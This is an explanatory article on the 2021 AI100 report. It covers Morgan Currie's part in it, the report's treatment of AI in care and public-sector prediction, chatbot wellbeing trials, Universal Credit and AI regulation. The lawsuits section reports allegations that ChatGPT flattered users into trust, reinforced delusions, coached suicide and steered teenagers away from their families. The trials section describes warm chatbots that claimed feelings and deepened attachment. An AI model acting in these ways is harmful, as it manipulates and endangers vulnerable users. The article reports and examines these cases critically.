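# Morgan Currie and the 2021 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence

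## What was the 2021 AI100 study, and what was Morgan Currie's part in it?

Morgan Currie teaches at the University of Edinburgh and studies how public bodies collect data and automate their services. She and 16 others wrote *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the second report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 is a Stanford University project that assesses the state of AI and its effects on society about every five years, and its founders intend it to run for at least a century. Currie had already helped to organise one of the two workshops that the 2021 report drew on, but it is hard to tell which of the report's ideas came from her.

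### A study meant to last a century

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked a panel of colleagues how AI might affect society in the long run. The panel met for three days at Asilomar in California and wrote a short report. The reactions led Horvitz to design AI100, a much longer programme in which successive groups of experts would study the same subject. He and his wife Mary paid for it, according to GeekWire, and it began in December 2014.

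A Standing Committee oversees the project. It sets the questions for each report and recruits a chair. The committee and chair then assemble a Study Panel, which writes the report. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel. Its September 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, covered eight areas of life in North American cities, from transport to entertainment.

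Grosz and Stone (2018) recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the organisers had expected to have several years to choose the first panel's topic and bring in social scientists and humanists. Within months, AI was getting so much public attention that the committee shortened the schedule. Barbara Grosz chaired the committee at the time, so this account comes from the people responsible. They acknowledge that the rush left the panel "less geographically and field diverse than ideal", as some readers had pointed out. AI100 then added social scientists and humanists to the Standing Committee and sought a wider range of contributors, which is how Currie became involved.

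### The making of the 2021 report

The enlarged committee invited researchers around the world to propose workshops, received more than 100 proposals, and funded two. Coding Caring, held at Stanford in May 2019, covered the use of AI in caring for people who need physical or emotional help. Prediction in Practice, held at Cornell Tech that June, covered AI predictions of human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and what such predictions leave out about people's circumstances.

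The committee drew on both workshops to write its charge, "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions", which set out what the next panel should study. The 2016 panel had limited itself to North American cities, but the new one was to consider people worldwide, and especially uses of AI that affect them personally, such as loan approvals, criminal sentencing, healthcare and emotional care. The committee's preface dates the charge to the summer of 2019, although AI100 files it as the 2020 charge. If the earlier date is right, the committee probably worked from the workshop discussions or from drafts, because the written report on Coding Caring is dated 31 October 2019.

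The committee recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, to chair the panel. Stone said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* that Littman was the first choice, partly because he was good at reconciling different views. The panel started work in mid-autumn 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and had to do everything remotely. Stone's earlier panel had drafted its sections together in a single day at a conference. AI100 published the 82-page report on 16 September 2021.

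Littman told the student newspaper that around half of his panel had expertise in social issues and not in technical computer science. The biographies at the back of the report bear this out. Eight members trained in computing or robotics: Littman himself, Craig Boutilier of Google, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony AI, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Julie Shah of MIT and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. The other nine were:

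- Ifeoma Ajunwa, a sociologist and lawyer at the University of North Carolina
- Guy Berger, an economist at LinkedIn
- Morgan Currie
- Gillian Hadfield, an economist and lawyer at the University of Toronto
- Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania
- Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell
- Terah Lyons, a technology policy specialist and former White House adviser
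- Steven Sloman, a psychologist at Brown
- Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh

On geography the change was smaller. Five of the 17 worked outside the United States, in Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia.

### Fourteen questions

The committee wanted the second report to set a pattern for all the later ones. Horvitz had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line, so the committee wrote 12 "standing questions" that each future panel could answer afresh, allowing readers to compare the answers over time. SQ2 is about the most important advances in AI, SQ7 is about how governments should act, and SQ10 is about the most pressing dangers. SQ12 is a question for engineers about whether building human ways of thinking into machines helps in the long run. SQ1, unlike the others, is a request for pictures that show the progress of AI, and the panel met it by putting a picture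 in each of the other answers.

Two more questions came from the workshops. WQ1, from Prediction in Practice, is about AI predictions in high-stakes public decisions. WQ2, from Coding Caring, is about the challenges and opportunities of using AI to look after people in need. The panel put short summaries of all 14 answers at the front and comments on individual passages of the 2016 report at the back. Some of these comments are blunt. The panel called one forecast for 2020 "overly optimistic, in retrospect".

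The pattern has held so far. In November 2026 a third panel, led by Michael Wooldridge, reported on twelve standing questions and two "deep dives", according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Seminar The AI 100* (2026).

### Currie's career and her two roles

Currie trained in information studies. Her University of Edinburgh staff profile, *Morgan Currie*, lists a master's degree in new media from Amsterdam, followed by a degree in library and information science and a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles. She finished the doctorate in 2017 and held a research post at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab before moving to Edinburgh.

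Much of her early work is about official records and the people who contest them. She and her colleagues wrote about data on killings by police in Los Angeles County, and about volunteers who copied government climate data because they feared the Trump administration would remove it. She has also written about how cities publish their data, and has mapped Edinburgh's cultural life with local organisations. She uses interviews, observation and mapmaking with residents. Four months before the AI100 report came out, she and a co-author published an article titled "Numbers will not save us". Her papers on Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age social security payment, all appeared after the panel had finished.

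Currie's short biography on page 72 of the 2021 report fits this career. Its list of her subjects includes open data, administrative data (the records public bodies keep in the course of their work), "automation in the welfare state" and activists' use of data. It also lists her as one of the organisers of Coding Caring.

The plan for that workshop, published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy and civil society, names Currie as one of four conveners, with Jessica Feldman, Johannes Himmelreich and Fay Niker. Niker, a political philosopher, chaired the workshop, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led snapshot of artificial intelligence reveals challenges*. The four conveners signed the workshop's report, which appeared in *Coding Caring* (Niker, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2019). AI100 later credited two more organisers, Thomas Arnold and Andrew Elder. AIhub's *One Hundred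 Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021) lists Himmelreich and Arnold, but not Currie, as speakers at the international AI conference where AI100 presented its plans.

Of the twelve people who organised the two workshops, only Currie and Levy went on to join the Study Panel. Levy had helped to organise Prediction in Practice, so the panel included one organiser from each workshop. This may well have been deliberate, as a way to carry the discussions over into the panel, but neither the committee's preface nor Stone's remarks to the Brown newspaper give that as the reason for choosing either of them.

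AI100 has described the report's authors in two ways, and only the broader description fits Currie. The abstract of *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, which Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2022) posted on a public archive of research papers in October 2022, describes all 17 as "deeply rooted in AI research". The Edinburgh Futures Institute repeated the phrase when Vallor joined the Standing Committee. The report's preface also refers to an insider's view, but it counts as insiders both the people who create AI algorithms and those who "study their influence on society as their main professional activity".

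Currie belongs with the second group. Her list of publications contains no technical AI research, and even the wider description did not quite fit her in 2021, when much of her work concerned maps, archives and public records and did not involve AI. This hardly counts against her, because after the complaints about the first panel, the committee had looked for people who did not build the technology. The press release from Brown University (2021) was more accurate in listing "computer science, public policy, psychology, sociology and other disciplines".

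### Who wrote what

The panel presents the 14 answers as joint work. The answer on care has no byline, and readers can't infer Currie's share from the order of the names, because Littman comes first as chair and the other 16 follow in alphabetical order.

Other people also worked on the wording. In the acknowledgements, the panel thanks the Standing Committee for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices", and Hillary Rosner, Philip Higgs and Stephen Miller for help with writing and editing. It singles out Stone for negotiating solutions to the "not-uncommon differences of opinion" among the contributors. Littman recalled less conflict on the panel than he had expected, and both accounts may be true. After this review and editing, a sentence could differ noticeably from its first draft.

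Two names are on record for those first drafts. Hadfield "took the lead on SQ3", the answer on the field's grand challenges, according to *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute. She directed the institute, so it was in a position to know. Shah, the only person to sit on both the 2016 and 2021 panels, led the work on the comments about the earlier report.

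If other answers had lead authors as SQ3 did, Currie is the obvious candidate for WQ2, but there are others. Vallor works on the ethics of AI and robotics, Levy's biography lists "care/intimacy" among her subjects, and Doshi-Velez develops machine learning for healthcare. The footnotes do not show who led WQ2. Those to WQ1 cite two papers that Levy co-wrote, so that answer at least draws on her research. Those to WQ2 cite none of Currie's own research. They cite the workshop's report and credit two points to its discussions, but do not identify who raised them. The workshop therefore certainly influenced WQ2, but it is unclear how much Currie herself contributed.

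Currie does not appear to have commented publicly on the panel's work. Her Edinburgh profile lists the 2019 workshop report among her publications but omits the 2021 one. The omission is weak evidence of which report she regards as hers, because staff profiles are often incomplete and hers still lists a 2022 book chapter as forthcoming.

The documents show that Currie co-organised Coding Caring, sat on the Study Panel, and signed the workshop report with three colleagues and the 2021 report with 16 others. Any claim that a particular passage of the 2021 report reflects her influence is an inference from her expertise and her other writing, and needs to be marked as one.

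## What did Currie's workshop on AI and care conclude, and what did the report take from it?

Participants in the Coding Caring workshop concluded that nobody can build care itself into a machine, and that technology should support the people who give care instead of replacing them. The Study Panel adopted this advice almost unchanged but was more cautious about the reason for it. The panel also reused wording that Currie and her fellow conveners had written before the workshop. No other text in the 2021 report can be traced so closely to her, although she shares the credit with three others.

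### The conveners' plan

Currie, Feldman, Himmelreich and Niker used the term "Intimate AI" for technology that helps to look after people or takes over the job. In the plan published by Stanford PACS, their examples were smart home devices that diagnose Alzheimer's disease and supervise children, pet avatars that watch over dementia patients, and chatbots that help to treat veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. They expected such products to spread on the promise of solving serious social problems cheaply, and they wanted to discuss the ethics before that happened. They set four main questions:

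- What understanding of care and well-being do existing products embody, whether or not their designers intended it?
- How, if at all, can technology have capacities such as attentiveness, compassion and trustworthiness?
- Which values should govern Intimate AI, and how can designers put them into practice?
- Which forms of care can Intimate AI give better than a human can?

The last question takes for granted that there are some, so the conveners were not simply looking for reasons to keep machines out.

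They planned to draw on several bodies of theory, including bioethics and labour theory. The feminist ethics of care, which Nel Noddings, Joan Tronto and others developed from the 1980s onwards, had the clearest influence. It starts from relationships in which one person depends on another, such as parent and child or nurse and patient, and judges conduct by how well people notice and respond to each other's needs. Care fits badly into moral theories based on adding up benefits or on universal rules because it usually grows out of close personal relationships, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *The Biology, Philosophy and Politics of Caregiving* (2025). The approach is feminist partly because women have done most care work, often for little or no pay, while moral philosophers gave it little attention.

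The conveners wanted participants to begin with this theory rather than with particular kinds of care work. Participants would first describe the relational, physical and psychological sides of care and propose when these could or should be automated. In a design challenge, they would then turn their values into recommendations for products. The conveners also promised a report for the next Study Panel, at least two articles for the general public and a special issue of an academic journal.

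### What the workshop concluded

Stanford News summarised the workshop's argument in November 2019, a month after the conveners' report, Niker and colleagues' *Coding Caring: Human Values for an Intimate AI*, came out. A device can remind patients to take their medicine or keep track of their health, but nobody can turn empathy and emotional support into a commodity or break them down into tasks with a defined outcome. The participants therefore recommended fitting new technology into caregivers' existing relationships with the people they look after.

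This means the answer to the conveners' second question is no, and it changes the third. Even if designers can't give a machine compassion, they can design it to leave time and room for a compassionate person.

Niker was the only convener Stanford News quoted. She said that care is "not a problem to be solved" and called the idea of a technical fix for loneliness "baffling". She also worried that technology could freeze out human contact, and hoped that the next AI100 report would help to prevent this "ice age". Currie signed the report with Niker, but might not have put the case so strongly.

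If care by definition needs a person who gives time and attention, then no machine can provide it, however well its users do. A weakness of this argument is that it doesn't settle whether people are worse off with the machine, especially those who would otherwise have nobody.

### What the panel took over

The panel's answer to WQ2 fills about three pages of the 2021 report, and its opening closely follows the conveners' plan. It lists the same human values that Intimate AI unsettles, in the same order from privacy to trust, and changes the plan's last item, "the very concept of care itself", only to "the very idea of care itself". The pet avatars and the veterans also reappear. The panel toned down the example of smart home devices, which now remind Alzheimer's patients to take their medication instead of diagnosing the disease.

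Currie was the only Coding Caring organiser on the panel, so she is the most likely person to have brought in this text. But the wording could also have come through the Standing Committee, which had drawn on the workshop too.

The panel was more positive about the technology than the workshop had been. In the answer AI100 published, the panel called AI an "extraordinary" set of tools for supporting caregivers. Its examples include phone apps that let rural patients monitor chronic wounds from home, wheelchairs that help children avoid obstacles, and robots that have improved the language and social skills of children with autism in trials. The panel then repeated the workshop's rule that AI should supplement or augment caring relationships, not replace them. In dementia care, for instance, it expected people who know the patient's condition and needs intimately, not companion robots, to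 make decisions.

The panel justified the rule by citing Noddings, who sees care as more than meeting a need. She describes it as a relationship that takes time, commitment and attention, and that should help the person receiving care become more independent. The panel argued that robots may offer an illusion of care, because they are not moral agents and sacrifice nothing for their patients. It added that good care requires respect and dignity, which "we simply do not know how to code into procedural algorithms".

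The panel's claim is weaker than the workshop's, because it concerns what engineers knew how to do in 2021 and not what is possible. It also fits today's chatbots poorly. Developers train language models on examples rather than writing rules for respect into them, and the models can produce considerate replies that no programmer specified. The panel's sentence may still be literally true, but we can no longer infer much from it about how such a system will treat someone.

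The panel also acknowledged that some patients may prefer a machine for help with intimate bodily functions, because it does not judge them and may protect their privacy or dignity. This is compatible with the claim about coding dignity, because the patient is spared embarrassment by the absence of another person, which doesn't require the machine to respect anyone. A harder problem is that a machine in the bathroom may also collect data, and the panel did not connect this case with its warnings about surveillance.

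### Which of the wider themes survived

Besides their four questions, the conveners had listed four problems in the economics and politics of care. Of these, constant data collection is best reflected in the report. The panel discussed ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, which lets relatives check activity sensors and a camera from an app. The relatives may then control the data instead of the person living with the robot. A footnote credits this point to the workshop. The other footnote crediting the workshop concerns hospitals that adopted electronic records with little input from doctors and nurses. The panel used this example to warn about introducing care technology without oversight. Currie's research on public data makes her a plausible source for either point, but any participant could have raised them.

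The report covered the workshop's concern about racial and gender stereotypes in less detail. The panel asked whether care devices reinforce them and gave one example, companion robots that speak only in a female voice. It said more about current care workers, who are often women, badly paid and held in low esteem, and warned that maintaining the machines could create new invisible labour.

The panel left out care work that crosses borders, which is odd because its report was meant to look beyond North America. The workshop's conveners had wanted to discuss working relationships that span the global north and south and "create intimacy from a distance". The panel cited expected shortages of 370,000 care workers in Japan by 2025 and 4 million in the European Union by 2030, but did not mention migrant carers or people who might provide care remotely from poorer countries.

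The panel also didn't mention loneliness by name. The conveners had called it superficial to treat loneliness, trauma and stress without dealing with their causes. The panel kept the general argument. It called the problems of care "largely economic, political, and cultural", rejected market-led technical fixes, and wanted money to go into better human care. It also feared that relatives and state services would use technology to shed their responsibilities. But it never applied this argument to loneliness, which was Niker's main example and later became a common reason for using chatbots.

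The summary at the front of the report includes even less of the workshop's conclusions. AI100's *Workshop Questions and Responses*, which reproduces that summary, covers the rule that AI should supplement human care rather than replace it, the privacy case and the limits of code. It omits surveillance, stereotypes and the conditions of care workers.

### What trials of chatbots have found

Trials can show whether people benefit from using a chatbot, though not whether it really cares about them. The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized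 for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that among the 106 who used it, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. Users also said they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

These results are evidence that people can get real help from a machine. They don't show that it can replace a therapist, because the comparison group was still waiting for treatment. The researchers warned that such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

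Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made a tougher comparison in a smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. The therapy chatbot group did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They described the trial as a pilot study and thought a larger, longer one might show a clearer effect.

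The evidence on companionship is less encouraging. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version about either personal matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

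People liked the warm versions more at first and felt slightly better after talking to them, but both effects faded. They still grew more attached, becoming sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, even as they felt less understood. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who had discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations replaced something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

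This is close to what the panel feared when it wrote about illusory care. But the participants came from the general population and the model was not built for therapy, so the study does not contradict the Therabot results.

Heavy use may carry more risk. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, in nine groups that varied by topic and by whether they used voice or text. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. Participants chose how long to talk, however, so a worsening mood may have led to more use. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no chatbot-free group, so the researchers could not say why. Four of the researchers worked for OpenAI,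 which makes ChatGPT.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial, which did include people who used no chatbot. The 183 participants either talked to an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

Together, these trials support the panel's rule as cautious advice, more clearly for companionship than for therapy. None tested the physical or dementia care that took up much of WQ2. Fetterolf and colleagues (2025) argue that hopes of replacing human carers for older people are often illusory, because people remain crucial even where technology is in constant use.

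### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Some of the most serious claims of harm are now before the courts. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds allegations of dangerous medical advice, coaching in suicide and false compassion towards vulnerable people. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents or friends. If that is true, the chatbot was displacing human relationships, which the panel had warned against.

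These allegations are unproven. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then.

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The panel had wanted regulators to act much earlier, by approving care technologies before they went on sale. But that rule could easily have missed ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and most of them had used general-purpose chatbots.

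## What did the report say about governments using and regulating AI?

The Study Panel gave public agencies detailed advice on using AI but was much vaguer about how governments should regulate it. In WQ1, it warned that choosing what a computer should predict is political, and that even a good tool can fail in an agency it doesn't suit. In SQ7, it mostly described what governments were already doing. Currie's later research on Universal Credit addresses some of the same issues as WQ1, but from the perspective of the people who depend on an agency's decisions.

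### Turning a public problem into a prediction

WQ1 of the AI100 report, *How are AI-driven predictions made in high-stakes public contexts*, came out of the Prediction in Practice workshop, where people who had designed algorithms for public agencies met academics from fields as different as computer science and social work. It starts with questions that agencies would like a computer to answer: which students will succeed at college, which defendants will turn up for a court date, and who will benefit most from a housing subsidy.

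A computer can't answer a question about "benefit" until somebody replaces the word with something an agency can measure. The panel called this step problem formalisation. It often happens gradually while engineers build the system, so an agency may settle an important policy question without noticing. The panel thought it could also give the public a say, because officials have to decide what their vague aims mean in practice.

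A city with few permanent homes to offer might want to give them to the homeless people who need them most. It could define need as how likely someone is to rely on public assistance in future, or as how likely they are to return to homeless services. Under the first definition, a chronically ill man with relatives to stay with might rank above a healthy worker who keeps losing rented rooms. Under the second, he might rank below that worker.

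The panel's other example concerns subsidies for families at risk of a sudden loss of income. A slight change in an agency's stated goal can reverse the order in which families get help. The example comes from a 2020 paper by Rediet Abebe, Jon Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg, who compared the goal of reducing the number of families expected to fall into hardship with the goal of reducing the risk to whichever family is in most danger.

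Suppose the agency can afford one subsidy. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Family A has a 90% chance of falling into hardship, which the money would cut to 80%. Family B has a 40% chance, which the money would cut to 5%.

| Who gets the subsidy | Expected number of families in hardship | Highest risk to any family |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 | 80% |
| Family B | 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 | 90% |

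The first goal favours family B and the second favours family A. Better data wouldn't settle the matter, because both calculations already use the same predictions. The officials have to decide whether they care more about helping as many families as possible or about protecting the worst off. An agency that ranked families only by risk would choose A without considering how much good the money would do.

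Choosing the wrong thing for software to predict can also cause unintended harm. In its answer on the dangers of AI, AI100 describes software from the health company Optum that selected patients for extra care. The designers left race out of the calculation but used a patient's future cost to the health system as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 a year less than care for other patients with the same medical needs, so they seemed healthier than they were, and even perfect cost predictions could have led the software to select the wrong people.

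The panel also wanted agencies to ask whether they needed a prediction at all, since a technical fix can hide the causes of a social problem. It suggested that researchers might use AI to predict the behaviour of powerful public institutions as well as that of the least powerful people.

### Fitting the tool to the agency

The panel disliked the word "deployment" because it suggests that an agency can simply start using a finished product. It preferred "integration", which means fitting the tool to the agency's existing routines, incentives and staff. Judges, caseworkers and police officers decide how to act on the tool's scores. A caseworker may ignore a score they distrust, or accept one without reading the file because they have too many cases.

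This led the panel to recommend designing systems in genuine consultation with frontline workers and affected communities. It also wanted developers to record the social conditions in which a model was likely to work, so that other agencies could judge whether to adopt it. The panel asked who would maintain the system, which matters because a public body may find it easier to fund buying software than keeping it up to date.

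The panel's main example of failure was the rush to use AI in treating COVID-19. Researchers had trouble sharing good data, too few of them understood both medicine and data science, and many expected too much of the technology. These serious problems mostly explain why the models were bad, not why a good model might fail in a particular hospital. The panel gave a better example in its answer on dangers, where it notes that a difference in how doctors order clinical tests can cause errors in a system that predicts which patients will get worse. The system might then work in one hospital and fail in another whose patients are no different.

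The panel addressed conflict between levels of government in a single sentence in WQ1, observing that a state or region may build an algorithm with goals that local decision-makers don't share. It cited a 2019 article by Alicia Solow-Niederman, YooJung Choi and Guy Van den Broeck about a California law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments.

The choice of a cut-off can create such a conflict. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing a court date, and the state counts anything over 25% as high risk. A county judge may have released such defendants for years because the county reminds them of their hearings and drives them to court. The judge now has to detain them or overrule the tool. The prediction may also be wrong for this county if the developers used data from places without such help.

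The panel usually advised consulting frontline workers, but that doesn't resolve this and may only reveal that the county and the state disagree. The state can also reasonably argue that a single standard gives defendants in neighbouring counties the same treatment. The panel didn't say whose goals should prevail.

### What Currie found in Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit across Great Britain. Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) drew on 44 interviews with claimants and found that dealing with the system took time and money and caused emotional strain, which researchers call administrative burden. A study of this size can't establish how common each problem is, but interviews can reveal burdens that are missing from a department's own records, such as the hours claimants spend on a claim, which are harder for the DWP to count than its staff's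 hours.

In WQ1 the panel told agencies to consider the "visible and invisible labor" an algorithm depends on, but the only workers it then named were officials. Claimants also do some of the work, without pay, when they enter information online, check the system's calculations and try to get mistakes corrected.

A court case about paydays shows how an automated rule can harm a claimant. The DWP calculates Universal Credit in monthly assessment periods, using wage data that employers send to the tax authority. It ignores a parent's wages up to a set amount each month, called the work allowance, and reduces the benefit as wages rise above that. Some people are paid at the end of the month, close to the start of a new assessment period. If payday falls on a weekend, the employer may pay early, and the software then counts two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

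Suppose a mother earns £1,000 a month, has a work allowance of £400 and would get £1,000 of benefit if she had no wages. She loses 55p of benefit for every pound she earns above the allowance. In a normal month she loses £330 and gets £670, which makes £1,340 over two months. If both months' wages arrive in the first period, she loses 55% of £1,600, which is £880, and gets only £120. She gets the full £1,000 in the next period, for a total of £1,120. Her job and pay have not changed, but she is £220 worse off because she could use only one of her two allowances, and she has had to get through a month on £120 of benefit.

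Four working single mothers challenged this rule, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the DWP had acted irrationally by not correcting the problem. The government changed the regulations that November. Currie's 2025 work also concerns working single mothers, for whom a sudden drop in benefit can be especially hard to absorb without a second wage.

The payday rule is simple arithmetic that involves no prediction, and the panel probably would not have called it AI. But somebody had to decide what "earnings in a month" meant, and that definition caused the harm, much as the definition of need did in the panel's own examples. An agency could follow all the advice about machine learning and still make this mistake.

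Currie's research on fraud detection is closer to the subject of WQ1. Her study of 51 freedom of information requests concerned how the DWP looks for fraud, for which it has used predictive software. Such requests are a slow way to study an algorithm, because the department can refuse them or answer only in part, but they can uncover important evidence. In December 2024 The Guardian reported on an internal DWP assessment of software that picked out Universal Credit claims for fraud checks. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request. The software wrongly selected some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP said that its staff still made the final decisions.

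The panel had suggested that researchers study powerful institutions, and Currie did something similar here, although she used official documents rather than AI. Despite this similarity, the footnotes in WQ1 suggest that the organisers of Prediction in Practice wrote it, rather than Currie. Three of the organisers, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and David Robinson, wrote a paper with Levy and others that the panel cited twice, and Kleinberg also co-wrote the paper on family subsidies.

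### What the panel told regulators

The Standing Committee had asked how governments should act. In AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?*, the panel mostly describes what governments had done so far. The PDF edition puts the full answer under a different heading, "What are governments doing to ensure that AI is developed and used responsibly?"

More than 60 countries had started national AI initiatives in the previous five years, but few had passed laws specifically about AI, apart from rules on data. Some of the existing laws were meant to permit the use of AI. For example, 24 countries had allowed self-driving vehicles in limited settings by 2020. Companies and other organisations had published at least 117 sets of AI principles between 2015 and 2020. The panel thought company principles were of little use if they didn't fit with rules that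 governments could enforce.

The panel's only detailed case study covered weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement. Countries had debated them at the United Nations since 2013, but only Belgium had passed a law on them. In November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules but did not agree on whether they would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty".

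The panel blamed much of the difficulty on speed, writing that "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly". It said that to catch up, agencies could study what makes regulation work, as the US Food and Drug Administration does, or test new technology at special sites, as aviation authorities do with drones. Governments could also hire private companies as regulators, an idea that panel member Gillian Hadfield had proposed with Jack Clark. The panel said these ideas deserved more thought but didn't rank them or discuss how a private regulator might come to depend on the companies it regulated.

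The panel mentioned algorithmic impact assessments in both SQ7 and WQ1, and compared them to the environmental studies that engineers carry out before starting a large project. It did not say who should carry out an assessment, whether the public should see it, or what should happen if the results were bad. Canada already had rules on some of these points. Since 2020 its federal departments have had to complete and publish an assessment before using an automated system to make or support many kinds of decision, and to tell people how to challenge the result. In SQ7 the panel mentioned a different Canadian measure, Bill C-11, which would have given people a stronger right to an explanation than EU law did. The bill lapsed when Canada called an election, a month before AI100 published the report.

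An assessment might have caught the payday problem if someone had tested the calculation with real payroll dates. But it would have had to cover employers' habits as well as the software, and no assessment before launch can foresee everything. So the regular audits and expiry dates for models that the panel suggested in WQ1 would still be necessary.

### The European Union's delayed rules

The panel called the EU the most active government body in proposing rules for AI. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, five months before the report came out, and the Act became law in 2024. It sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who can get essential benefits or to reduce and reclaim them. The Act will generally require public bodies to do what the panel proposed and assess how such a system could affect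 people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

That duty does not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late. By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the original proposal, so the panel's remark about slow governments has held up well.

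The Act would not have helped the mothers in the payday case even if it had been in force. It doesn't bind the DWP, because Britain has left the EU, and its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Data protection law can apply to such software, since it covers some fully automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

### Challenging a decision

The panel considered people who want to contest a decision, but not in WQ1, where it asked how an agency could correct a system that wasn't working and who should audit it. Those are questions for officials and auditors, and the panel didn't discuss there what a claimant should do about a wrong payment.

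In SQ7, the panel mentioned the need for "due process and recourse" in decisions made with AI. In the answer on dangers, it went further, warning that people may lose any chance of redress if they lack the information to bring a legal claim. In SQ3, it argued that independent outsiders must be able to check an AI system's explanation of its actions. The panel also cited a Dutch court's ruling against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, but only in a footnote to a passage about efficiency. This case is perhaps the closest in the report to Currie's later work.

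The panel said little in these passages about how much time, money and patience it takes to make a challenge. The interviews by Bennett, Currie and Podoletz suggest that a right to appeal is much less useful to someone who has already used up all three on the claim itself.

An ordinary appeal may not be enough. The Court of Appeal accepted that the DWP had applied its regulations correctly to the four mothers, so they could not have won by showing a software error. They had to persuade judges that it was irrational for the department to leave the rule unchanged.

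## How was the report received, and how have its judgments held up?

The 2021 Study Panel underestimated how fast AI would improve, as the third AI100 panel pointed out in 2026. The 2021 panel was much better at identifying social harms, several of which have grown since. It is less clear whether its low expectations of the technology also led it to pay too little attention to the risk of losing control of AI.

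### The dangers in SQ10

The first of the dangers that the panel discussed at length on pages 53 to 55 is techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can cure any problem "when it is merely a tool". One of the panel's examples was automated social services. A system meant to speed up applications can become so rigid that it shuts out migrants and other people whose circumstances don't fit its categories. This is the passage in SQ10 closest to Currie's research on welfare, but that doesn't show that she wrote it.

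The panel also warned that people trust automated decisions because they look neutral. In 2018 Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had learned from the company's past hiring to favour men. Courts may also trust risk scores too much, treating a probability as a fact about the defendant. When an agency or company hides its data and methods, the people affected may never find out how it reached a decision.

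The panel used its strongest language about disinformation. It thought deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) and automated accounts could make AI "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism".

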